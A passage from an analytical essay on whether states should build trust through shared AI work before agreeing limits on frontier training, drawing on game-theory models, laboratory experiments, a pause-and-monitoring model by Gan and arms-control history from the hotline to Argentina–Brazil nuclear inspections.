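Kydd's two rounds leave open how quickly the stakes should grow. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) studies a long partnership in which the partners jointly set the stakes and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. They start small and learn about each other as the stakes rise. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that in the most efficient versions of this partnership, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly, and trustworthy ones can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. The quick separation depends on the partners keeping to the best schedule. The outcome changes if they can renegotiate along the way, as governments nearly always can. After a few successful steps, they may want to skip ahead to higher stakes, and an untrustworthy state that expects this has a reason to behave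 well until then.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start cooperating without negotiating. One side would announce a series of small, visible concessions, carry them out on schedule, and invite the other side to respond in kind. It would continue for a while even without a response, take larger steps once the rival reciprocated, and keep enough weapons to retaliate if attacked. The approach became known as GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

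Osgood kept the opening moves small so that the side making them would risk little. By Kydd's reasoning, such moves reveal little, because an untrustworthy state could also make them safely, and trust should grow mainly as the steps get larger. A government applying GRIT to AI might begin by publishing the location and capacity of its largest data centres. Pausing its own frontier training would be much more convincing, but if a rival could overtake it within months, a pause would conflict with Osgood's requirement that the state remain able to defend itself.

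### Bargaining over the terms

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) raises a difficulty that trust does not remove. A long future makes it easier for states to comply with an agreement but harder for them to reach one. States that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating, but they also have more to gain by holding out for better terms, because they will live with the result for longer.

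Suppose a state would gain 1 unit a year from better terms and would lose 4 units for each year without an agreement. If the agreement will last two years, the state would lose more from one year of delay than it could gain from better terms. If it will last 20 years, the state could hold out for almost five years and still gain overall, provided the other side gives in.

Fearon's argument supports starting with shared work that doesn't affect later terms, since states have little reason to bargain hard over it. But governments may expect the first arrangement to settle how they will measure compute or whose institute will run the tests. They would then bargain over it almost as hard as over a binding limit. They could instead begin with a short, renewable limit. States would have less reason to bargain hard over its terms, but they would also lose less by cheating, because they would forfeit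 less future cooperation.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they examined how an agreement can become more demanding, and recommended starting with few members instead of weak obligations. States that want deep cooperation would begin among themselves and admit others as they became willing to accept the same terms. If every state joins at the start, the least willing members weaken the first agreement and then help decide whether to strengthen it.

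If five states would accept limits of strictness up to 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale, the limit is 2 when all five must agree and 5 when a majority decides. The two states willing to accept the strictest limits could set a limit of 8 on their own, then require newcomers to accept it. This counts against a framework convention that is open to everyone, because reluctant states would help negotiate every later protocol.

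However, a club of eager states without the United States and China would leave most frontier training outside its limits. Belfield's plan and *Chips for Peace* partly avoid this problem by starting with the countries that supply advanced chips. A deal between the United States and China alone would also fit the argument for having few members, but only if both wanted a strict limit.

### Laboratory games with growing stakes

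Even when nobody wants to cheat, people may hold back because they doubt that others will contribute. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether growing stakes help people overcome this doubt. They recruited 256 people in Beijing, mostly students, and put them in groups of four. In each period, every player received 20 points and could either give a fixed number of them, the stake, to a common project or give nothing. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their stake. Players could not communicate. They learned only whether all four had given, and didn't know what later stakes would be.

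The groups played for 12 periods, and in the last six they all faced the same high stake, usually 14 points. Some groups had faced that stake from the start, while others played six periods at 2 points and then jumped to it. In the gradual treatment, the stake rose by 2 points each period, from 2 to 12, before reaching the final level. In the seventh period, the first in which every group faced the high stake, 12 of the 18 gradual groups succeeded, compared with six of the 18 that jumped and three of the 18 that had started high.

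Ye and colleagues explain the result through players' beliefs. Players who succeed at one stake become more confident about a slightly higher one, but learn less about a much higher one. Among groups that had succeeded in the previous period, over 90% of those whose stakes rose gradually succeeded again each time, while fewer than half of the others succeeded when the stake jumped. A group that failed once seldom recovered.

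The samples are small. Over the last six periods, the difference between gradual growth and the sudden jump narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the difference between jumping and starting high could easily be chance. Gradual growth also doesn't always work better. In an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen, which Ye and colleagues cite, a subsidy for contributions to a public good revived cooperation better when it rose all at once than when it rose slowly.

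The trust that players had built also faded when they changed partners. When the Beijing players moved to new groups, 86% of those from the gradual treatment contributed at first, against 74% of the rest. The difference soon disappeared as those from the gradual treatment found their new partners less reliable. A government that has learned to work with one foreign administration may have the same experience with the next.

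If these results carry over to AI, moving straight from joint tests to a halt would resemble the sudden jump. It would be closer to the gradual treatment if states first declared their chips, then gave notice of large training runs, and then agreed to a high threshold that they lowered over time. But no player in the Beijing game could gain by holding back while the others gave. The game models states that all want a limit but doubt that the others will go through with it, which is a milder problem than a rival that wants to cheat.

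Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied a game in which players do gain by cheating. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 students played 1,100 two-round games with changing partners. In each round, a player could take some points or give the other player three times as many. The points a player could take totaled 10 over the two rounds, and the experimenters varied how many of them came in the second.

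Students cooperated more in the first of two rounds when most of the stakes came in the second. First-round cooperation rose from 17% when the second round carried 10% of the stakes to 78% when it carried 90%, while second-round cooperation fell from 38% to 8%. Pairs earned the most, a combined 32.7 points, when the second round carried 60% of the stakes, compared with about 25 when all the stakes fell in one round. A statistical fit estimated the best share at 65%, which implies that the stakes in the second round should be slightly less than double those in the first.

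Mutual cooperation in the first round rarely continued into the second. Both players cooperated in the first round in 232 of the games with points at stake in both rounds. In the second round, both defected in 127 of those games and both cooperated again in only 26. The students knew that the second round was the last, which encourages defection. Treaties rarely have an announced last round, but a government might act as if it were in one if it expected a secret training run to give it a permanent lead.

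In a follow-up experiment, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), players proposed how to divide the stakes between rounds, and the computer chose one of each pair's two proposals. Players gradually moved towards starting small, and payoffs were again highest when 60% of the stakes were in the second round. Pairs also earned more than when the experimenters had imposed the same division. This result is encouraging for staged agreements, since governments would design the stages themselves.

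Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model directly with 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. A computer assigned each player payoffs that made them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

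The main directional predictions held. At the smallest first-round stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move revealed little about whether a player was trustworthy. At the largest stakes, they made nearly 85%, but many trustworthy players no longer dared to cooperate. Trustworthy pairs therefore cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

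But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. It predicts that trustworthy pairs will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. In the experiment, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40% with all levels of trust combined, and only 54% with high initial trust. With low trust, at least 60% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes.

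Yoder and Haynes trace part of the shortfall to excessive pessimism. Even when first-round cooperation was the better bet for a trustworthy player, 43% of choices were to defect. These defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. A well-chosen first step therefore seems to help, but two governments that both want a limit could take that step and still fail to agree on one.

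### Pledges, reviews and uncertain dangers

Many cooperative arrangements call for governments to state goals and report on progress without binding them to either. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this method, which the Paris Agreement on climate change uses. They put 195 German students in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100.

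Each group chose a target, its members pledged individual amounts, and then they contributed in two stages. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. In some groups, the players also graded each other after the pledges, between the two contributions, or at the end.

Players in the graded groups pledged more, and in two of the three versions they also set higher targets, but their contributions changed less. Grading at the end had the largest effect, raising contributions by 19% and cutting the average probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, though the increase in contributions could be due to chance (p = 0.112). In every version, average pledges were below the target and average contributions were below the pledges. Groups that contributed a lot had all pledged a lot, but many players pledged generously and then gave little. Governments that review each other's AI safety plans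 could similarly improve those plans without much changing how they train AI.

Shared work might help more by showing where the danger lies. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that a group will avert a catastrophe when its members are fairly sure how much effort this takes, but not when they are very unsure. If the required effort is clear, each member can see that holding back may cause the disaster, but if it is uncertain, one member's effort changes the risk only slightly and holding back becomes tempting. Their laboratory results strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour changed sharply around the level of uncertainty that separates success from failure.

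Joint testing could therefore make a limit easier to keep, even without building trust, if it showed at what level models become dangerous. But because the change in behaviour is sharp, a modest improvement in knowledge could achieve nothing. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, governments may be so far from the point where behaviour changes that years of better testing would not bring them to it.

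### Which terms the public accepts

Leaders must also defend a limit at home. For *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about proposed agreements whose details varied at random. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, shared the costs fairly, covered more countries and included a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. A first agreement on AI may therefore be able to include penalties and still be popular. But a halt to frontier training could seem expensive to people who expect AI to bring new medicines or higher wages.

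In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz used two US survey experiments to study a narrower AI question, public support for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents were more willing to develop these weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups might develop them. Public support for restraint seems to depend on rivals' behaviour, much as a trustworthy state's restraint does in Kydd's model. But people may feel differently about general-purpose models they use every day.

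Both studies compare proposals at a single moment, so they can't show whether several years of joint testing would change anyone's mind about a limit. In an experiment on frontier training, researchers could describe the same limit to everyone and vary whether shared work had come first. They could also vary the threshold, the penalties and the inspectors' nationality. They would need Chinese as well as American respondents, since an agreement popular in only one of the two countries would be unlikely to succeed.

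### From students to governments

A laboratory experiment can test whether a mechanism works when all of its assumptions hold, because the experimenter sets each player's preferences through payments and changes one condition at a time. Students responded to costly signals under these conditions, though more weakly than the model predicts. If they had ignored the signals, the result would have cast serious doubt on Kydd's argument.

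The percentages don't transfer to governments. The Beijing players earned about three dollars on average, and the Wisconsin students at most $24. Students decide alone and within minutes, while governments have advisers, intelligence agencies and time to consult. Students also gather information and handle uncertainty differently from military officers, according to a 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz. Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may act more rationally than their sample, in which case reassurance would work better than it did in the laboratory. But officials may be more suspicious than students, because part of their job is to prepare for the worst.

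Governments can also talk to each other and inspect each other's sites, which the students could not do, and this should make trust easier to build. But the players in these games know how large each step is and what it pays. A government must guess how much its rival gives up by making a concession, and the rival may change after an election or a change of leader. In the laboratory, taking several small steps first also doesn't make it harder to cooperate at the final stakes. Governments may find a training limit harder to keep after several years of small steps, because the response window may have shrunk.

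## Models in which delay makes a limit harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long two countries would both have reason to keep a pause on frontier development. According to Gan, the response window can shrink during a pause even if every party complies.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Its inputs are illustrative, so the dates below show how the argument works and don't forecast how long a treaty would last.

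### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. The leader is at 0 when the pause begins, and the follower is six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, and by learning from the leader's discoveries, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month (10.6% in the main example), so it helps a lot when the gap is wide and hardly at all when the gap is nearly closed. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it draws near. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the ratio of its progress from diffusion to its progress from its own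 research when the leader stops.

Gan took the six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and calculated the other values from them. If a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, u must be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies roughly 80% of the follower's progress. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81%, but nobody has measured this share.

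A leader that pauses alone has about a year before the follower passes it. If both countries pause and continue their safety research, the gap stays the same. In Gan's simulation, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 7% if both pause for 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the probability is 79% if both pause for 24 months.

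In the simulation, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up. The global probability falls to 41% if the leader instead devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout. A country that regulates alone could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on when its rules slow development.

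### Two conditions on monitoring

Each country in the game chooses between pausing and secretly advancing. The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, and that the countries share control equally unless one advances and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and advancing subtracts 0.8. A country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond. It gets 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control.

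Each country gets 3.2 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so it would rather cheat. Both are untrustworthy in Kydd's sense, and a costly signal could not reassure either of them. Only monitoring can sustain the agreement, and the monitoring must meet two conditions.

Monitoring must deter a breakout. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 from restarting and only 0.6 from waiting. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from keeping the limit. If inspectors detect breakouts at an average rate of m per month, their chance of detecting one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).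 Reaching 32% requires m = 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required detection rate.

Monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains by cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times the monitoring rate m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains by cooperating.

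Deterrence in this sense is a low standard, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need a rate of about 0.19 a month even at the start of the pause, which is roughly three and a half times the rate either country would pay for.

### Why the window shrinks

Compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, which doubles the follower's research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore covers the same gap in less time.

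| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed, per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries in the model meant to pause for 36 months, but they can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspectors. Plan A's pause would be longer, at five years.

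An inspection standard that works at the start can also fail later. Suppose the countries require inspectors to detect any breakout within a year. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 overtakes the leader 8.61 months later, so inspectors who find the programme after ten months have met the standard but are too late.

Gan calls this shrinking window the agreement's clock, which starts when the pause starts. Gan does not model the years before signature, so the result doesn't imply that a limit signed in 2027 would last longer than one signed in 2030. How fast the window shrinks depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last only until month 10.9, and if compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. In this model, a pause that also froze the stock of chips would therefore keep the window from shrinking, provided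 inspectors could find the chips.

### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
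| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never |
| The same follower, with monitoring at half the cost | About 5 (calculated from Gan's formula) |

In Gan's model, equal safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. This is one of the few results in the formal literature in which shared safety work directly prolongs a limit. However, the countries would have to verify the research, and in the model they conduct it during the pause.

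Cheaper monitoring helps more, and at half the cost the agreement survives almost to its scheduled end. After month 31.8, the remaining pause is shorter than the catch-up time, so the leader would resume development before a breakout could succeed.

The date comes much sooner when the rivals are closely matched. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. If it has as much compute as the leader and is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the countries could never begin a pause.

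Gan's main example may be too hopeful about cooperation between the United States and China. The follower in that example does as much independent research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. IFP estimates that China has about 10% as much compute as the United States and its allies. A follower that had a tenth of the leader's compute and used it as well as the leader does would fall between two of Gan's cases, one in which cooperation lasts until month 8.0 and one in which it lasts until month 2.5.

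When two countries are equally capable, one that cheats by advancing in secret takes the lead at once, so an agreement between them can last only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, the two countries can sustain cooperation until month 12.4. If six months is enough, they can't sustain it at all.

If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in an open race, the follower would gain less from a pause that preserved that split, and the last month would fall from 18.9 to 10.8.

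### Where the model is weakest

The game assumes that being overtaken is a disaster for the leader. But in the main example, a follower that cheated for the full 36 months would pass the paused leader and still lose the race, because the leader would restart on schedule and reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example for attacking or coercing its rival.

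The chances of catastrophe in the game are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation. When Gan uses the simulated figures, 80% if both race and 2.3% if both pause, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible later because safety research gradually makes a race more survivable.

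If governments did enough of that research before the pause, they might avoid the vulnerable first six months, which would be a reason to begin with shared safety work even if it built no trust. But this argument depends on very high risk. In a milder version, where racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

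A more basic objection is to the assumption that each country would rather cheat than comply, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the race to artificial general intelligence has this form. They argue that racing increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than its supporters believe. If they are right, a government that understands its own interests needs less deterrence to comply.

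With Gan's payoffs, a small increase in perceived risk would remove the incentive to break out secretly. If a country believed that its own secret advance carried a 34% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, a successful breakout would be worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, no more than complying. Joint testing could therefore deter breakouts, as inspections would, if it convinced both governments that the danger comes from their own systems as well as their rival's.

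Gan also leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and any effect of the pause on how much compute countries buy. False alarms would make the agreement more fragile, but Fearon's argument about long futures implies that the prospect of renewing it repeatedly could make it more stable.

### What this implies for the order

Any lesson about whether cooperation or limits should come first is an inference from the model, and it could support either order. Governments' rivals may catch up while they do preparatory work, which shortens the window for a pause. But monitoring may also become cheaper in that time, which matters because a pause cannot begin in the model if monitoring costs twice the baseline.

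In a rough comparison based on Gan's figures, if the countries postpone the pause and spend the time on research that halves the cost of monitoring, the pause can last 31.8 months instead of 18.9, provided nothing else changes. If the follower acquires the leader's compute during the delay, the pause can last only about five months. If the follower's own research instead rises from 13% to 42% of the leader's pace, interpolating between Gan's results gives a pause of about 18 months, so the savings on monitoring only offset the effect of the follower's faster research.

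If monitoring is already cheap enough for a pause to begin, the countries can sign the agreement first and improve their methods during the pause. They would need to halve the cost of monitoring before month 18.9 to keep the agreement going. If monitoring is still too expensive, work on verification has to come before the limit. The case for starting with cooperation is therefore strongest when nobody can yet check a limit at an acceptable cost, and it applies to work that lowers that cost. Meetings and joint tests that leave the cost unchanged do not lengthen the pause unless they change what governments believe about the danger.

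In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and faster diffusion would shorten it. Shared safety work could therefore shorten the catch-up time if it spreads methods that improve capability.

### When a growing power cannot bind itself

The visible gap between Gan's two countries never changes during the pause. When the balance of power is shifting, a bargain can fail for another reason. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why two states may fight even if each knows exactly what the other wants and can do. To avoid war, a state that expects to grow stronger could promise its rival a generous share of whatever they are disputing. But once it is stronger, it will want to break that promise, and no higher authority can stop it. The rival foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

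This happens only if the shift in power is large compared with the cost of war. Suppose war destroys 20% of the value of what the states are disputing, and the declining state would win 60% of the time today. It can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the original value if it fights now. If its chance of winning will soon fall to 30%, its rival will be able to demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% and leave it 44%, so it does better by fighting now. If its chance will fall only to 40%, the rival will be able to demand 48% and leave it 52%, so it prefers peace. In this example, a declining state that cares about the distant future does better by fighting now if its chance of winning will fall by more than 25 percentage points.

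Racing could take the place of war in a dispute over AI. A leader might accept a limit that preserved its position, but a follower that expects to have far more compute in five years cannot credibly promise to keep accepting second place, so the leader may prefer to press its advantage now. Meetings and joint tests would not solve this problem, because it remains even when each side fully understands the other. Learning more can even make agreement less likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to satisfy them.

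Gradual shifts in power are less dangerous than sudden ones. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which states bargain over territory that is itself a source of power. They reach one settlement after another without fighting as long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when conceding a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, would shift it sharply. By analogy, two governments could more easily keep a limit that they loosened in small steps than one whose expiry let one of them suddenly gain a large lead.

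A leader may also be unable to bind itself to a deal. It could pay a follower to stay out of the race, but the follower would have to trust it to keep paying. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a different exchange, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The shared knowledge lets the follower resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. The model fits a combined bargain over limits and benefits, but it is in tension with Gan's result, because a more capable follower also leaves less time to respond to a breakout.

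### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Models of technology races suggest that whether information exchange is the safest place to begin, as it usually seems to be, depends on what the countries learn and how close they are in the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, for example, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Unlike the public, teams may dislike losing to a rival almost as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and measure it from 0 to 1.

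"Racing to the Precipice" compares teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Take two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front. The order of the last two cases reverses if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both are public.

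In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead has the chance of winning rise with the lead. It calls a race decisive when small leads raise that chance a lot. A state with a lead of 0.2 might have a 55% chance of winning a race of low decisiveness and a 98% chance of winning a very decisive one.

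When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting safety would be unlikely to change the result, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the United States, which hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made.

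People may behave less calmly than the model's distant followers. In the preregistered study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under different levels of maximum private risk, and they were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. Hostility may also matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a follower with only moderate hostility towards the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

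The danger for the United States and China is that they learn they are nearly level in AI capabilities while both are still free to race. Sharing methods for testing or securing models reveals less about who is ahead than sharing capability scores does, so it is a safer first step. Detailed accounts of compute and capabilities are more useful once a limit applies, because governments can then use them to check compliance rather than to decide how fast to race.

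## Past cases where cooperation came before limits

Several treaties that limit weapons or pollution followed years of cooperation between the same governments. Rivals set up a hotline, observed each other's military exercises, toured each other's nuclear plants and pooled earthquake recordings before they negotiated limits on related subjects. Scher and colleagues draw on this kind of history when they argue that arms control grows in stages.

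Three questions help show whether the earlier shared work contributed to the limit. Did the negotiators use its data, methods or people? Was there another cause, such as a change of leader, an alarming discovery or a cheap substitute for what the limit restricted? Did states that had skipped the shared work accept the limit anyway? If negotiators reused the work, it probably improved the limit or sped up agreement, but governments might have signed without it.

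The six cases below can't show how often cooperation leads to limits, because in all of them governments at least negotiated over a limit. Historians write less about expert groups and hotlines that never led to such negotiations.

### The hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet delegates in Geneva agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. It ran over a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The Federation of American Scientists records that the American government wanted to reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider measures would follow. Forty-six days after the agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial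 Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The hotline can hardly have caused the treaty. The three governments had begun negotiating a test ban in 1958, and Kennedy had announced the final round of talks ten days before the hotline agreement. The hotline produced no data or methods that the test-ban negotiators could use. Both agreements probably owe more to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work for nuclear disarmament, notes that draft plans for a hotline had existed since 1954 and that the crisis finally led to its adoption. Britain had no part in the hotline but was still an original party to the treaty. Within months, more than 100 countries had signed the treaty, though France and China refused.

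Agreeing to the hotline also revealed little about either side's intentions, in Kydd's sense, because a government that planned to cheat on a test ban would want a reliable line in a crisis as much as an honest government would.

### Military exercises and the limits on European armies

Thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War promised at Helsinki in August 1975 to give three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. In January 1984 the same states met in Stockholm to negotiate a stronger agreement. They spent the first 18 months arguing over the purpose of the conference, because the Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations and NATO wanted concrete measures. The talks began to make progress after Mikhail Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in Geneva in late 1985, and in the summer of 1986 the Soviet Union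 said it would accept inspections on its own territory.

The main measures in the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) were advance notice of military activities, foreign observers and a yearly calendar of exercises. The notice period doubled to 42 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union also accepted, for the first time, foreign inspections of conventional forces deep inside its territory without its permission. Four years later, in November 1990, 22 states from NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks and set similar ceilings on artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters.

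Some of this work carried over. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, credits Stockholm with teaching governments the importance of exact definitions and of promises that others can check, both of which officials need when they have to count tanks. Inspectors made few visits under the Stockholm rules, and Lundin thinks the visits mattered more for showing that governments meant to comply than for preventing surprise attacks. Military commanders in several countries, including the Soviet Union, had strongly resisted the inspections, which suggests that accepting them was a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes.

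But the change of leader in Moscow explains the 1990 treaty better than the earlier cooperation does. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had negotiated over troop cuts in Vienna since 1973 and agreed on nothing, although the Helsinki measures were in place for most of that time. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, accepted inspections the following year, and announced in December 1988 that he would cut his forces by half a million. The Stockholm measures may have helped convince NATO that Soviet policy had changed, but the change had already happened. Nobody can say whether a country without that experience would have signed the treaty, because all 22 signatories had taken part in the Stockholm talks.

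The limits did not outlast the political conditions that produced them. In *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, Wallner judged the agreements of the early 1990s largely ineffective against new kinds of conflict, especially ethnic and religious ones. The OSCE's *Early Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* describes the treaty as unravelling with no replacement in sight, and Russia left it in 2023.

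### Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear plants

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that neighbours suspected would lead to a bomb. Both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American campaign to restrict their access to nuclear technology gave them a shared grievance. In 1979 their military governments settled a long dispute over hydroelectric dams, and in 1980 they agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy.

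Argentina returned to elected government in December 1983 and Brazil to civilian rule in 1985. Both new governments inherited sensitive plants that no international inspector visited, and both kept open the option of building nuclear explosives for "peaceful" uses such as excavation. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* credits Argentina with the first move to resolve this situation. In July 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín showed his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, the uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had built in secret. In return, Sarney showed Alfonsín Brazil's own enrichment site the next year.

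Nuclear Engineering International reports that in November 1990 the presidents of Argentina and Brazil announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections, and opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. In July 1991 they signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It prohibits testing, making or using nuclear weapons, and created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other country.

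The limit grew out of the visits and the contacts between engineers. The accounting system announced in 1990 became ABACC's main tool, and scientists and diplomats who had spent years on the exchanges helped design the agency. The visits were also informative, because a government that planned to enrich uranium for a bomb would have been reluctant to show its rival where it did so and how far it had got.

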